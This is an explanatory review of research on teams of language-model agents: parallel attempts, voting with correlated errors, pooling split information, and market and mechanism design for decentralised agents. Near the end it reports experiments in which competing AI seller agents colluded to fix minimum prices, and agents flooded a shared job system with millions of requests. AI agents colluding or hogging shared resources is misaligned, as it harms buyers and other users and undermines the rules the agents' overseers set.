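Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* that putting every agent in one team wastes the benefit of repeated tries, even if communication makes each attempt better. They gave copies of Qwen3.8, a 27-billion-parameter model, 12 hours on each of 12 tasks that a program could score, from speeding up graphics-chip code to formalising a mathematical proof. Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on ten of the 12 tasks, and scored 27 per cent higher on average. They also beat one team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried such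 a large team, by 8 to 30 per cent.

Their explanation uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a single attempt's score. If scores are roughly normal, the best of N attempts is expected to score

μ + σaₙ

where aₙ is about 1.5 for ten attempts and 2.5 for 100. On one task, a single agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The best of 100 agents should then score about 52.1 + 2.5 × 11.8 ≈ 82, and the best of ten teams about 79.0 + 1.5 × 8.5 ≈ 92. One team of 100 is a single attempt, so it gets only its own average. This formula predicted whether teams would win on nine of the 12 tasks, and it did worst where the scores were far from normal.

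Wang and colleagues also compared a team with one agent given the same total agent-hours, though only on that one task. Doubling an agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7, while adding a partner for the original 6 hours raised it by 5.4 points. According to Anchan and Sen, independent attempts eventually beat longer thinking at equal compute if the failures shared by all the attempts are rarer than the failures that remain however long one agent thinks.

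### Combining different models

The teams so far were copies of one model. Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, combined three: o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. One member studied the team's earlier attempts at 15 competition mathematics problems and proposed ways to organise the discussion, such as who should speak when and who should check what. The researchers kept the best strategies and applied them unchanged to new problems. The team ran all of them (up to ten) on each problem, and one member picked the final answer.

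On five sets of mathematics and physics problems, the team averaged 66.7 per cent and its strongest member averaged 48.8 per cent. In a fairer comparison, a single agent, o3-mini, played all the roles in turn with about the same total budget. It scored 58.7 per cent, eight points below the team.

The mixture of models accounts for much of this lead. Three copies of o3-mini using the same strategies scored 56.0 per cent, slightly less than o3-mini playing every role alone. So spreading the roles over several agents did not appear to help by itself on these problems. A single program that called all three models and followed the same script would do what the team did.

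Pappu and colleagues also note that the team beat the ceiling of 59.0 per cent, the share of problems that at least one member solved alone. This comparison is less strict than it looks, because the ceiling counts only the members' individual answers, while the team could discuss each problem for up to ten rounds. But some answers clearly came from the discussion. On one problem, all three members were wrong at first. o3-mini had the right method but miscounted, DeepSeek corrected the count, and Claude checked the result.

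The method helped much less on science, general knowledge and logic. On these problems, a different team of three models scored 72.8 per cent and the single model with the same budget scored 72.1. At least one of the team's candidate solutions was correct on 87.9 per cent of the problems, so the team often produced the right answer but failed to choose it.

### What teams cost

Token counts matter less to a buyer than the bill and the waiting time. *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), from Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, compares the bill and the waiting time for single agents and teams. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each built 50 web applications from written specifications, first alone and then as a lead agent with up to five subagents at once. The score is the share of tests that an application passes.

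| Model and reasoning effort | One agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6%, $1.22, 12 min | 84.9%, $3.07, 12 min |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0%, $4.82, 38 min | 90.4%, $8.54, 28 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5%, $4.08, 20 min | 91.2%, $9.10, 27 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8%, $23.77, 75 min | 93.2%, $122, 174 min |

Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, so the budgets were not matched. The extra cost comes mostly from each subagent rereading its own copy of the specification and its notes at every step. The only statistically significant gain was Sol's 7.3 points at medium effort. A straight line between Sol's two single-agent results gives a rough estimate of 83.5 per cent for a single agent at the team's price of $3.07, close to the team's 84.9. A single agent with slightly more reasoning effort would probably have done about as well for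 the same money.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) compares a single agent with two kinds of team at equal cost, using GPT-6.1 Sol to build whole software repositories. On one of its two benchmarks, the single agent scored higher than both kinds of team at every budget from about $1 to $5. On the other, neither kind of team scored higher than the single agent at equal cost. The teams were faster, however. On the first benchmark, a team took 10 minutes to reach 80 per cent of the single agent's final score, while the single agent took 15.

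In a search for software flaws, however, a team used fewer tokens per flaw than agents working separately. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 copies of Claude Mythos Preview examined 15 open-source projects and shared a forum. They found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 tokens per flaw. Agents that worked separately, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens, or about 310,000 per flaw.

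But the team could search anywhere, and about half of the flaws it found lay outside the areas assigned to the separate agents. Within those areas, the two methods used similar numbers of tokens per flaw. The separate agents had a smaller budget and a narrower search, so the experiment can't show whether the team gained from communicating or from choosing where to look. Anthropic did not report a run in which separate agents could also search anywhere. The team missed nine of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, despite using four times as many tokens.

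### Why the results differ

Budget size explains a lot of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues' systems used about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, while Park and colleagues' teams of three wrote about 8 million, more than a thousand times as many. Messages take up a large part of a small budget. When Park and colleagues divided one agent's usual number of actions among five agents, the team did worse than a single agent on both games they tried. Even with full budgets, separate agents were ahead of the team on ARC-AGI-3 until each had written about 400,000 tokens, and the team that compressed the digit program trailed for the first hour.

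Kim and colleagues conclude that in teams of more than three or four agents, each member has too little room to reason. That seems right when the budget is small and fixed. But the teams of ten that worked for 12 hours did better than separate agents, so three or four is not a general limit on team size.

A larger budget helps only if the agents can tell which discoveries are worth keeping. A packing program gets a score each time it runs, and a game shows when a player completes a level. But in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the official tests run only after the agents have finished. Park and colleagues' team of two solved 60.7 per cent of these tasks, while two separate agents solved 62.4 per cent between them and one agent solved 52.5 per cent. In the paper's model, a task with no checkpoints has only one stage, so both formulas give the same time.

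Choosing the right answer is also difficult in question answering. Tran and Kiela gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 1,175 questions. The single agent was right on 389 and the relay on 337, but at least one of them was right on 461. A judge who always recognised the right answer would have reached 39 per cent, six points more than the single agent, but nothing in the task shows which answer is right.

Pappu and colleagues measured how well ten outside models could tell the team's correct solutions from its wrong ones. Across eight benchmarks, the easier the solutions were to tell apart, the more the team improved on its strongest member (a rank correlation of 0.90). Eight benchmarks is a small sample, and some of the correlation is built in, because the team's final score came from a judge choosing one of those same solutions.

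Whether a task splits into independent parts matters less than Kim and colleagues' results suggest. Independent parts clearly help a team, as in financial analysis, and they are the source of the time savings. But teams also did very well on the packing problem and the games, where each improvement depends on the last. The steps in the Minecraft tasks also depend on each other, but each one is easy, so an extra agent has nothing to find and only adds messages. Dependent steps seem to favour a team when each is a hard search and somebody can confirm the result before the others build on it.

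The remaining factor is how well one agent already does. Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. On two benchmarks they added later, this rule was right for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The statistical support for the exact figure is weaker, because it depends on how the effect of extra agents changes with the single agent's score. That relationship was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for their data coming from only six sets of tasks.

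Other results also suggest that a team adds less when a single agent already does the task well. When Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams added little on tasks that were easy for it but a lot on those that were still hard. Opus 5.5 built web applications about as well alone as in a team at medium effort. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra do well on ARC-AGI-3 without a team, so repeating the experiment with them would leave little for communication to improve. Pappu and colleagues used older models to avoid this ceiling, and it is unclear how much their teams' gains would shrink with current ones.

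## Does a group use what its members know?

Groups often give the wrong answer even when their members know enough to find the right one. Members' knowledge can add up in two ways. If everyone judges the same question and they make different mistakes, a vote can cancel many of the mistakes. This fails when members are so alike that they tend to make the same mistakes. If each member holds a different fact, the group can work out something that no member could alone, but only if they share their facts.

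### Votes that cancel mistakes

Suppose five members answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 70 per cent of the time, and whether one is right has no bearing on whether the others are. The majority is right when three, four or five members are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

The 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose which three or which four members are right. The group is right 83.7 per cent of the time, although no member is right more than 70 per cent of the time.

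The Marquis de Condorcet described the general pattern in 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches certainty. If each is right less than half the time, the majority is less accurate than a single voter. For example, when five independent voters are each right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 31.7 per cent of the time.

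Now suppose that in half of all cases the five members share one draw. Perhaps they have all read the same page, so they all give the same answer, which is right 70 per cent of the time. In the other half they are independent as before. The majority's accuracy falls to

0.5 × 0.700 + 0.5 × 0.837 = 0.768

Extra members help only in the half of cases where members judge independently. Even if the vote were always right in those cases, the group's accuracy would be only 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85.

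| Members | Always independent | One shared draw in half the cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 76.8% |
| 15 | 95.0% | 82.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 85% |

Copies of one language model are likely to be alike in this way. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same moment on a project to build a game, 18 of them gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

### How many members a team is worth

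Statisticians have a standard way to discount members who are alike. If the correlation between any two members' results is ρ, a group of N is worth

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent members, in the sense that the share of right answers varies as much from question to question as it would in an independent group of that size. The members who share a draw half the time have ρ = 0.5, so five of them are worth 5 / 3, or about 1.7. However many join, the group is never worth more than 1 / 0.5 = 2.

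Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, applied this formula to teams of language models. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, whose rope-pulling data, published in 1913, showed that each person contributes less as the group grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna let the correlation depend on team size through two parameters:

ρ = c × N^(−β)

If β is zero, the correlation stays at c, and the team's effective size never exceeds 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the correlation falls as the team grows, and the effective size keeps rising, but more and more slowly. The effective size keeps pace with the number of agents only if β is at least 1.

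To estimate c and β, a developer runs teams of two, three and five agents on at least 200 questions and measures how varied their final answers are, using 2ᴴ, where H is the entropy of the answers in bits. Four agents who all agree score 1, a two-two split scores 2, and four different answers score 4. The developer then fits c and β to the averages and uses them to predict the effective size of a larger team.

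On a set of hard arithmetic problems, for example, small teams of Qwen2.5 7B had a correlation of about 0.566 after debating. For a team of 30, the formula gives 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.566) = 1.72, and the measured value was 1.79. Across all tasks and conditions, predictions for larger teams were off by an average of 5.5 per cent for this model, 5.8 per cent for Ministral 8B and 11.9 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. A simpler version with a constant correlation did almost as well, with errors of 8.3, 6.6 and 14.1 per cent. The second parameter is therefore useful mainly where β is clearly above zero.

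Debate left the teams with very little variety. Thirty copies of Qwen2.5 7B were equivalent to 1.12 members on hard multiple-choice questions and 1.15 on graduate-level science. Copies of stronger models were even more alike. A version of Qwen more than four times larger had a higher c on all three sets of questions, and five copies of a model that reasons at length before answering were equivalent to 1.02 members.

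Variety alone does not show how well a team does, because the measure depends only on whether agents agree. A team of 30 that is unanimously right also counts as one member. On the arithmetic problems, 30 agents that reconsidered their own answers without seeing each other's counted as 6.1 members, more than three times as many as the debaters. Yet their votes were right 28.2 per cent of the time, against 26.4 per cent for the debaters, a difference that could be chance. Many of the extra answers were just different wrong numbers. A single agent was right only 10 per cent of the time, so reconsidering helped a great deal, but hearing from the others added nothing.

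Effective size also does not determine how accurate a vote will be. Bertalanič and Fortuna convert effective size into accuracy with a formula based on the normal curve. For the invented group with ρ = 0.5, the formula gives a limit of about 73 per cent, but the exact limit is 85 per cent. Accuracy depends on how the members' mistakes coincide, which a single correlation does not specify.

Agents in a debate learn from each other. On the arithmetic problems, a debating agent in a team of ten was about 18 times as likely to switch from a wrong answer to the right one as from the right answer to a wrong one. But agents tend to move together towards the most common answer, which is sometimes wrong. On the science questions, 48 per cent of the debates with 30 agents ended with everyone agreeing on a wrong answer, which no voting method can correct. The figure was 35 per cent when agents only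 reconsidered their own answers.

### Teams built from one model

In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy changes as a team grows. They put one to eight copies of a model in a conversation, each with its own personality, beliefs and expertise. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, reading everything said so far, and then the first agent wrote the answer.

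They report that accuracy rises with team size to a peak and then falls. With Qwen2.5 72B on abstract algebra, two agents scored 60.8 per cent, four scored 72.5 and eight scored 64.7. In this test, the researchers padded the conversations with neutral text to the same length for every team size, so longer conversations alone do not explain the fall. They attribute it to coordination problems, such as repetition and conflicting lines of reasoning. The pattern also appeared in AutoGen, another framework for agent conversations, where a team of Llama 3.1 70B agents scored 75 per cent on algebra with four or five members and 50 per cent with six.

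The evidence for the rise is weaker than the evidence for the fall. Each score comes from 17 questions asked three times, so the rise from 60.8 to 72.5 per cent is six more correct answers out of 51. Li, Gu and colleagues also claim the pattern only for teams that match or beat a single agent at two or more sizes, so part of the rise is built into the definition. The smaller models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, only got worse as agents joined. Llama 3.1 70B lost accuracy from the start in several subjects, including formal logic, where it fell from 58.8 per cent with one agent to 25.5 per cent with eight.

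One of their transcripts shows how a conversation can lose a correct line of reasoning. Three agents had to find which of the numbers 0 to 4 make x⁵ + 3x³ + x² + 2x divisible by 5. They correctly found that 0 works and 1 does not. Then one agent tested 2 in a different polynomial, the others accepted the result, and nobody tried 3 or 4. They answered that only 0 works, but 4 does too. A single agent testing the five numbers in order would have avoided the handoffs between agents, where the reasoning was lost.

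### Mixing different models

Combining different models, which should make different mistakes, brought a team's vote only slightly closer to the independent case in Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests. Using equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents raised the effective size of a debating team of 30 from 1.12 to 1.34 on the multiple-choice questions and from 1.79 to 2.25 on arithmetic.

The gain is small because models from different companies also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of many models. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes than weak ones, so the problem may grow as models improve.

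When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered legal questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. On average, the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found much the same when language models graded other models' work. The panel of nine was equivalent to about two independent judges and did not do meaningfully better than its best member.

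A group's best member can also be right more often than the majority when members make mistakes independently. Suppose one member is right 90 per cent of the time and two others 60 per cent, all independently. The majority is right only 79.2 per cent of the time, because the two weaker members can outvote the strong one. This may explain why more varied teams were not always more accurate in Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests. Their mixed team of 30 scored 44.5 per cent on the multiple-choice questions, while the all-Qwen team scored 57.9. On arithmetic, the mixed team scored 32.0 per cent and the all-Qwen team 26.4. The mixed teams answered fewer questions, so these comparisons are rough.

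Choosing which models vote therefore means weighing accuracy against variety. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that if models made independent errors, it would always be best to choose the most accurate ones. When they share errors, a less accurate but more varied set can do better. In the paper's illustration, a set from several model families with an average accuracy of 72 per cent answers a question correctly, while a set averaging 81 per cent gets it wrong because almost all its GPT models make the same mistake. Mixing helps when the models are about equally accurate and make different mistakes, so a developer has to measure both accuracy and how much the errors overlap.

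### Knowledge that no member has

Voting assumes that each member can attempt the whole question. Sometimes nobody can, because the relevant facts are split among them.

Suppose A knows that a couch will fit through the door if its legs come off, but not whether they do. B knows that the legs come off, but not whether the couch would then fit. Neither knows that the couch will fit, but this follows from what they know between them. Logicians say that a group has distributed knowledge of φ if φ follows from everything its members know, combined.

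ATEL defines what a single agent knows in terms of possible states. In the same terms, a group has distributed knowledge of φ if φ is true in every state that no member can rule out. There are four possible states here, since the legs either come off or do not and the couch either fits or does not. A rules out the state in which the legs come off and the couch does not fit, and B rules out both states in which the legs stay on. That leaves only the state in which the legs come off and the couch fits.

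Distributed knowledge is far weaker than mutual belief, since no member has to believe the fact or suspect that the group could work it out. A or B could turn it into ordinary knowledge by telling the other what they know, but neither may think to do so. A single agent with both facts would not need to be told anything, so researchers compare a group whose facts are split with one agent who has all of them.

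### Hidden profiles

In 1985, the social psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the standard test of whether groups pool their facts. In this test, called a hidden profile, the facts everyone has favour a wrong option, but the facts that only one member has favour the right one once they are combined.

For example, three people are choosing between two job candidates. All three know Xavier's four merits. Yolanda has six, but each person knows only two of them, with no overlap. Each person therefore arrives thinking Xavier is ahead by four merits to two, when Yolanda is ahead by six to four.

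*Consilience* (2026) summarises a 2012 meta-analysis of such experiments with people by Lu, Yuan and McLeod. Groups spent much more of their discussion on facts everyone knew than on facts only one member knew, and they were significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave this kind of task to both people and language models. In one scenario, four members have to choose where to evacuate to. They all know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that the school on North Hill lacks privacy. Each also knows one thing that the others do not:

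- The river is just below the level of the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel, which leaves North Hill. No fact rules out an option alone, so a member has little reason to think her own fact is important.

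On three such tasks, 12.5 per cent of people chose correctly before discussion and 38.5 per cent after it. Among people who had all the facts, 60.4 per cent chose correctly, so discussion closed about half the gap. For GPT-4.1 on the same tasks, it closed about a third. Li, Naito and Shirado then built a benchmark of 65 tasks, most of them written by GPT-4.1, and tested 15 models on it.

In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, groups of four Claude agents discussed a choice between two options, such as which candidate to hire or which property to buy, and then voted. The table gives the results of both studies, with Anthropic's in the last two rows.

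| Group | Right after discussion | One member with all the facts |
|---|---|---|
| People, three tasks | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1, same three tasks | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| Average of 15 models, 65 tasks | 30.1% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65 tasks | 67.1% | 98.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 85% | Near 100% |
| Other Claude models | 17–36% | Near 100% |

Most of the Claude groups did considerably worse than chance, which would be right half the time with two options. They agreed on the option that their shared facts favoured, as the designers of the task intended. Mythos 5 lost much less, and luck does not explain the difference, because each figure rests on 400 episodes. Anthropic concludes that performance improves with model intelligence, but that doing the task well alone is not enough to do it well in a group. All these models were close to perfect when they had every fact, and in the 65-task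 benchmark, too, a model's score with all the facts did not reliably predict its group's score.

### Why the facts stay private

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* distinguishes three ways a group can fail to combine its members' facts. The message format may lose necessary information, members may not identify and send the relevant facts, or recipients may not use those facts properly.

In Li, Naito and Shirado's tasks, the agents' main problem was picking out and sending facts. When the researchers made every agent state all its information in the first round, groups of GPT-4.1 agents were right 92.6 per cent of the time and groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents 98.2 per cent, so the agents could use the facts once they had them. The researchers had not told the agents that their information differed, so an agent had no indication that the others lacked the facts it held.

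A fact is more likely to come up when more members know it, even if nobody favours it. Suppose that each member of a group of four has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning each fact he knows. A fact known to all four comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent, and a fact known to one member comes up 30 per cent of the time. According to *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), people also share too little because sharing takes time and effort, and they prefer to mention facts that support the option they already like.

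When every private fact is needed, larger groups make the problem worse, because each extra member gives the group one more chance to miss something. If each member independently mentions a crucial fact 80 per cent of the time, all the facts come out 51 per cent of the time in a group of three and 21 per cent in a group of seven. In Li, Naito and Shirado's tests with GPT-4.1, discussion raised accuracy by 34.8 points in groups of three and by 0.6 points in groups of seven. The tests used only five to seven tasks for most group sizes, so the exact decline is uncertain. Voting is different, because an extra independent voter makes a group more accurate.

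Stating a fact does not guarantee that it affects the decision. Facts that more members know carry more weight in a group's judgement, and *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) reports a similar weighting in a language model that had only labels showing who knew what. In an experiment with human groups, a language model facilitator got members to share more, but their decisions did not improve. Anthropic notes that some members mention a private fact but do not press it once the group has reached a consensus.

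Agents can also fail when they know they need each other's data. In *Silo-Bench* (2026), each agent holds part of the data, and the group has to compute a result from all of it. The most common failure, at 37.2 per cent, was answering too soon. One agent in a group of 100 answered after contacting only 28 agents, and got 208 instead of 114. In another 29.9 per cent of failures, the agents did not agree on an answer. In one group of 100 computing a checksum, 86 agents settled on the same number and the other 14 gave 11 different ones. Some agents received all the data and still calculated wrongly.

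### What helped groups pool their facts

Li, Naito and Shirado tried several prompts with GPT-4.1 on their three original tasks, where the group's baseline accuracy was 23.3 per cent. Encouraging the agents to cooperate barely helped, with accuracy between 20 and 24 per cent. Accuracy rose to 36.7 per cent when the agents were told that their information differed, and to 46.7 per cent when they were told to share everything. Longer discussions did not reliably help either, since accuracy was higher after 15 rounds than after 20.

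Instructing one agent in four to disagree raised the score of GPT-4.1 groups from 23.3 to 49.2 per cent, presumably by delaying agreement until more facts came out. The same instruction cut the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 88.9 to 30.6 per cent, because those groups were already pooling their facts well on these tasks.

A short procedure did much better. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts, and votes. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7 to 80.0 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3 to 72.7 and the smaller Flash-Lite's from 4.3 to 74.3. Unlike forced disclosure, the procedure does not require agents to reveal everything, which matters if they work for different owners.

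The true gains are probably smaller, because the starting scores on these 18 tasks were unusually low. GPT-4.1 scored 32.1 per cent on the benchmark's full set of tasks for four agents, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0 per cent on all 65 tasks. The procedure still beat both figures by a wide margin.

In one case from *MASBench* (2026), an agent had to work out which of two people had more total wins across two competitions, but it did not have all the results. A rule for interacting led it to ask its partner for the missing results, and it corrected its answer. In a scheduling task from the same benchmark, agents with only a memory of earlier proposals could not agree on a time, but they agreed unanimously when they also had a set procedure.

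Groups also need to judge whom to believe. In a separate Anthropic experiment, an agent chose between routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but the reports overlapped enough for it to catch the lies by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent. An agent that readily accepts a lone dissenter's fact will do better on hidden profiles but worse against a liar, so making agents more or less trusting in general helps with one problem and worsens the other. People use reputations, courts and peer review to make trust depend on the source, and Anthropic notes that agents do not yet have an equivalent.

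## What is gained and lost without a central decision-maker?

Markets, courts, reputations and peer review help people work together when nobody is in charge of all of them. A group of agents may also have good reasons to do without a central decision-maker. A centre can do what the group does only if it can collect the members' information in time, does not break down, and every owner is willing to give it control.

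But agents that decide separately can duplicate work, get in each other's way or harm the group by pursuing their own interests. How much the group loses depends on the rules the agents follow. Markets provide the most familiar rules for people who decide separately.

### How prices carry information

Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, proposed running computer systems as markets. In their design, memory and processor time have owners, who charge the programs that use them. Those programs pass the cost on to whoever they serve, perhaps with a royalty for their author, so the final user pays for everything a request consumes. If that user also owns the machine, the money circulates inside it.

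Under a fixed rule such as round-robin scheduling, every running process gets an equal turn on the processor. If agents A and B run one process each, each gets half the processor. If A starts eight more, A gets nine tenths, and B's best response is to start more as well. Anthropic saw a similar result when its agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded the system with programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

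Under Miller and Drexler's alternative, programs bid for processor time in an auction, and their bids rise automatically until they succeed. Programs also pay rent for memory, and the system removes those that cannot pay.

Suppose a program can either store a result or recalculate it for each request. It gets five requests an hour, and each recalculation costs 2 cents of processor time, so storing the result saves 10 cents an hour. If memory costs 6 cents an hour, the program should store the result. Then another program finds a better use for the memory and bids the rent up to 12 cents. The first program should now delete its result, which frees the memory for the more valuable use. It can decide this from the new rent, without any information about the other program. If the cost of a recalculation then rises to 3 cents, storing the result saves 15 cents an hour and is worthwhile again.

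Miller and Drexler, taking the idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek, argue that decentralised planning can be more rational than central planning because it "involves more minds taking into account more total information". But Hayek allowed that someone with everybody's combined knowledge could reach the same result by giving orders. So he and supporters of central planning disagree about whether a planner can ever have that knowledge.

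Some evidence suggests that a market can work with very simple traders. In laboratory auctions, people who could only make and accept bids soon reached the prices that economic theory considers best, and auctions among simple programs were about as efficient as those among people. But these were small markets in clearly defined goods. The "thermal economy", another computational market, reportedly did worse than a single controller.

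### The price of anarchy

A price guides agents well only if it covers the costs they impose on others. In 1920, the economist Arthur Pigou gave an example in which it does not.

Two roads lead from one town to another. The wide road takes an hour however many drivers use it. The narrow road takes x hours if a fraction x of the drivers use it, so it takes half an hour with half the drivers and an hour with all of them. Since the narrow road never takes longer than the wide one, every driver takes it, and each trip takes an hour.

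If only a share x took the narrow road, the average time would be

x · x + (1 − x) · 1

The average travel time is lowest at x = 1/2, where it is 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 of an hour. Half the drivers would still spend an hour and the other half would spend 30 minutes, so nobody would be worse off. But this split would not last, because everyone on the wide road would rather switch.

An outcome is an equilibrium if no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost, which in Pigou's example is

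1 / (3/4) = 4/3

The two-road case matters more generally because the worst possible ratio depends on how delays grow with traffic, not on the shape of the network, as *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology* (Roughgarden, 2002) showed. If delays grow in a straight line and each driver is a tiny part of the traffic, total travel time under selfish driving is at most 4/3 of the best possible on any network. The limit rises to 5/2 if each user adds a noticeable amount of traffic, as a few agents sharing a server might, according to *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy* (Sakos, 2025).

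The loss can be much larger if delays grow steeply. If the narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours, the trip takes almost no time until the road is nearly full. Everyone still takes it and spends an hour, but the best arrangement averages about 0.28 hours, so the ratio between the two is about 3.5. This ratio grows without limit as the exponent increases.

The price of anarchy measures only the loss from self-interest, but agents can also do badly by all making the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a test in which nine copies of Anthropic's small model Haiku each sent a job to resource A or B without seeing what the others chose. A could complete six jobs and B two. Under one set of instructions, a shared record showed that A was working again after a failure, and in all 24 runs all nine agents chose A, so six jobs finished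 and B went unused.

This was not an equilibrium, because any one agent would have done better at B. If each agent had chosen A with a probability of about three-quarters, they would have completed 7.4 jobs on average. With someone assigning the jobs, they could have completed all eight that the resources could handle.

### What tolls and auctions can repair

A mechanism is a set of rules designed so that agents pursuing their own interests produce the result the designer wants. On Pigou's roads, a toll on the narrow road is enough to do this. If drivers value the toll as much as half an hour of their time, taking the narrow road is equivalent to a trip of x + 1/2 hours. This equals the travel time on the wide road when half the drivers take each road. The average travel time then falls to 3/4 of an hour.

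The toll alone does not benefit the drivers. Those on the narrow road spend half an hour and pay a toll worth another half, so everyone still gives up the equivalent of an hour. The whole gain goes to whoever collects the toll. If the collector shares the money equally among all the drivers, each gets back a quarter of an hour's worth and everybody is better off.

Agents may also lie about what something is worth to them, but auction rules can deal with this. Sandholm's price for a task, halfway between the manager's maximum and the winning bid, gives bidders a reason to overstate their costs. A second-price auction removes the reason to lie. Suppose an hour of processor time is worth 10 to A, 7 to B and 4 to C. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so if all three bid honestly, A wins and pays 7. A's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so A risks losing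 the hour when it could have won it for less than 10 if it bids too low, and paying more than the hour is worth if it bids too high.

Somebody still has to set and enforce these rules, and to set the right toll they need to know how much traffic slows as the road fills. Miller and Drexler point out that enforcement is easier inside a computer, because a system can make a rule impossible to break, while the law can usually only punish people afterwards.

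These rules fail if the agents collude. If B and C agree to bid nothing, A gets the processor free. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete to sell goods. Each had the same wholesale cost of 10 and aimed to maximise its own profit, so competition should have pushed prices down towards 10. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without a private channel, they still matched each other's prices exactly on the public listings board.

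Once sellers collude, the price no longer reflects what a good costs to make, and buyers do without things they would have bought at a competitive price. Hiding the list of prices would make collusion harder, but buyers need that list to compare sellers. The agents' similarity probably makes collusion easier too, since copies of one model tend to arrive at the same strategy without discussing it.

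### Central and peer teams

When all the agents share an owner and a goal, self-interest is less of a concern. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested whether the laws that govern networks of computers also describe such teams. Amdahl's law limits how much faster a job can get if only a part p of it can run in parallel. With s agents, the job runs at most

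S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. If 90 per cent of the work can run in parallel, five agents can be at most 1 / (0.1 + 0.18), or about 3.6 times as fast as one, and no number of agents can be more than 10 times as fast. If only half the work can run in parallel, the limit is 2.

Mieczkowski and colleagues gave 20 small programming tasks to teams of one to five copies of the same model, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. In one version 18 tasks were independent, and in another 16 depended on each other. As the law predicts, teams gained most on the independent tasks and almost nothing on the dependent ones. In most cases they fell short of the limit the law sets, even with independent tasks.

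The researchers assigned tasks in advance to some teams and let others, the peer teams, choose and discuss them. The median team with assigned tasks was 1.36 times as fast as one agent, while the median peer team was slower than one agent, at 0.88 times its speed. Peer teams also failed more tests along the way, with a median of 19 against 4 for teams with assigned tasks. Their members edited the same file at the same time, overwrote each other's finished work, and started tasks before the ones they depended on were ready. They also spent rounds sending messages without completing anything.

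Peer teams, where a free agent could take over unfinished work, coped better with slow members. In each round, the slowest agent finished a median of 1.4 seconds after the average one in a peer team, compared with 2.6 seconds in a team with assigned tasks. The difference would matter more with tasks that take hours.

This comparison favours the central arrangement because the researchers assigned the work themselves and knew which tasks depended on which. An orchestrator has to work out these dependencies, which uses tokens, and it may get them wrong. But it can also check the work, which Kim and colleagues found reduced the amplification of errors.

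### Nobody's job

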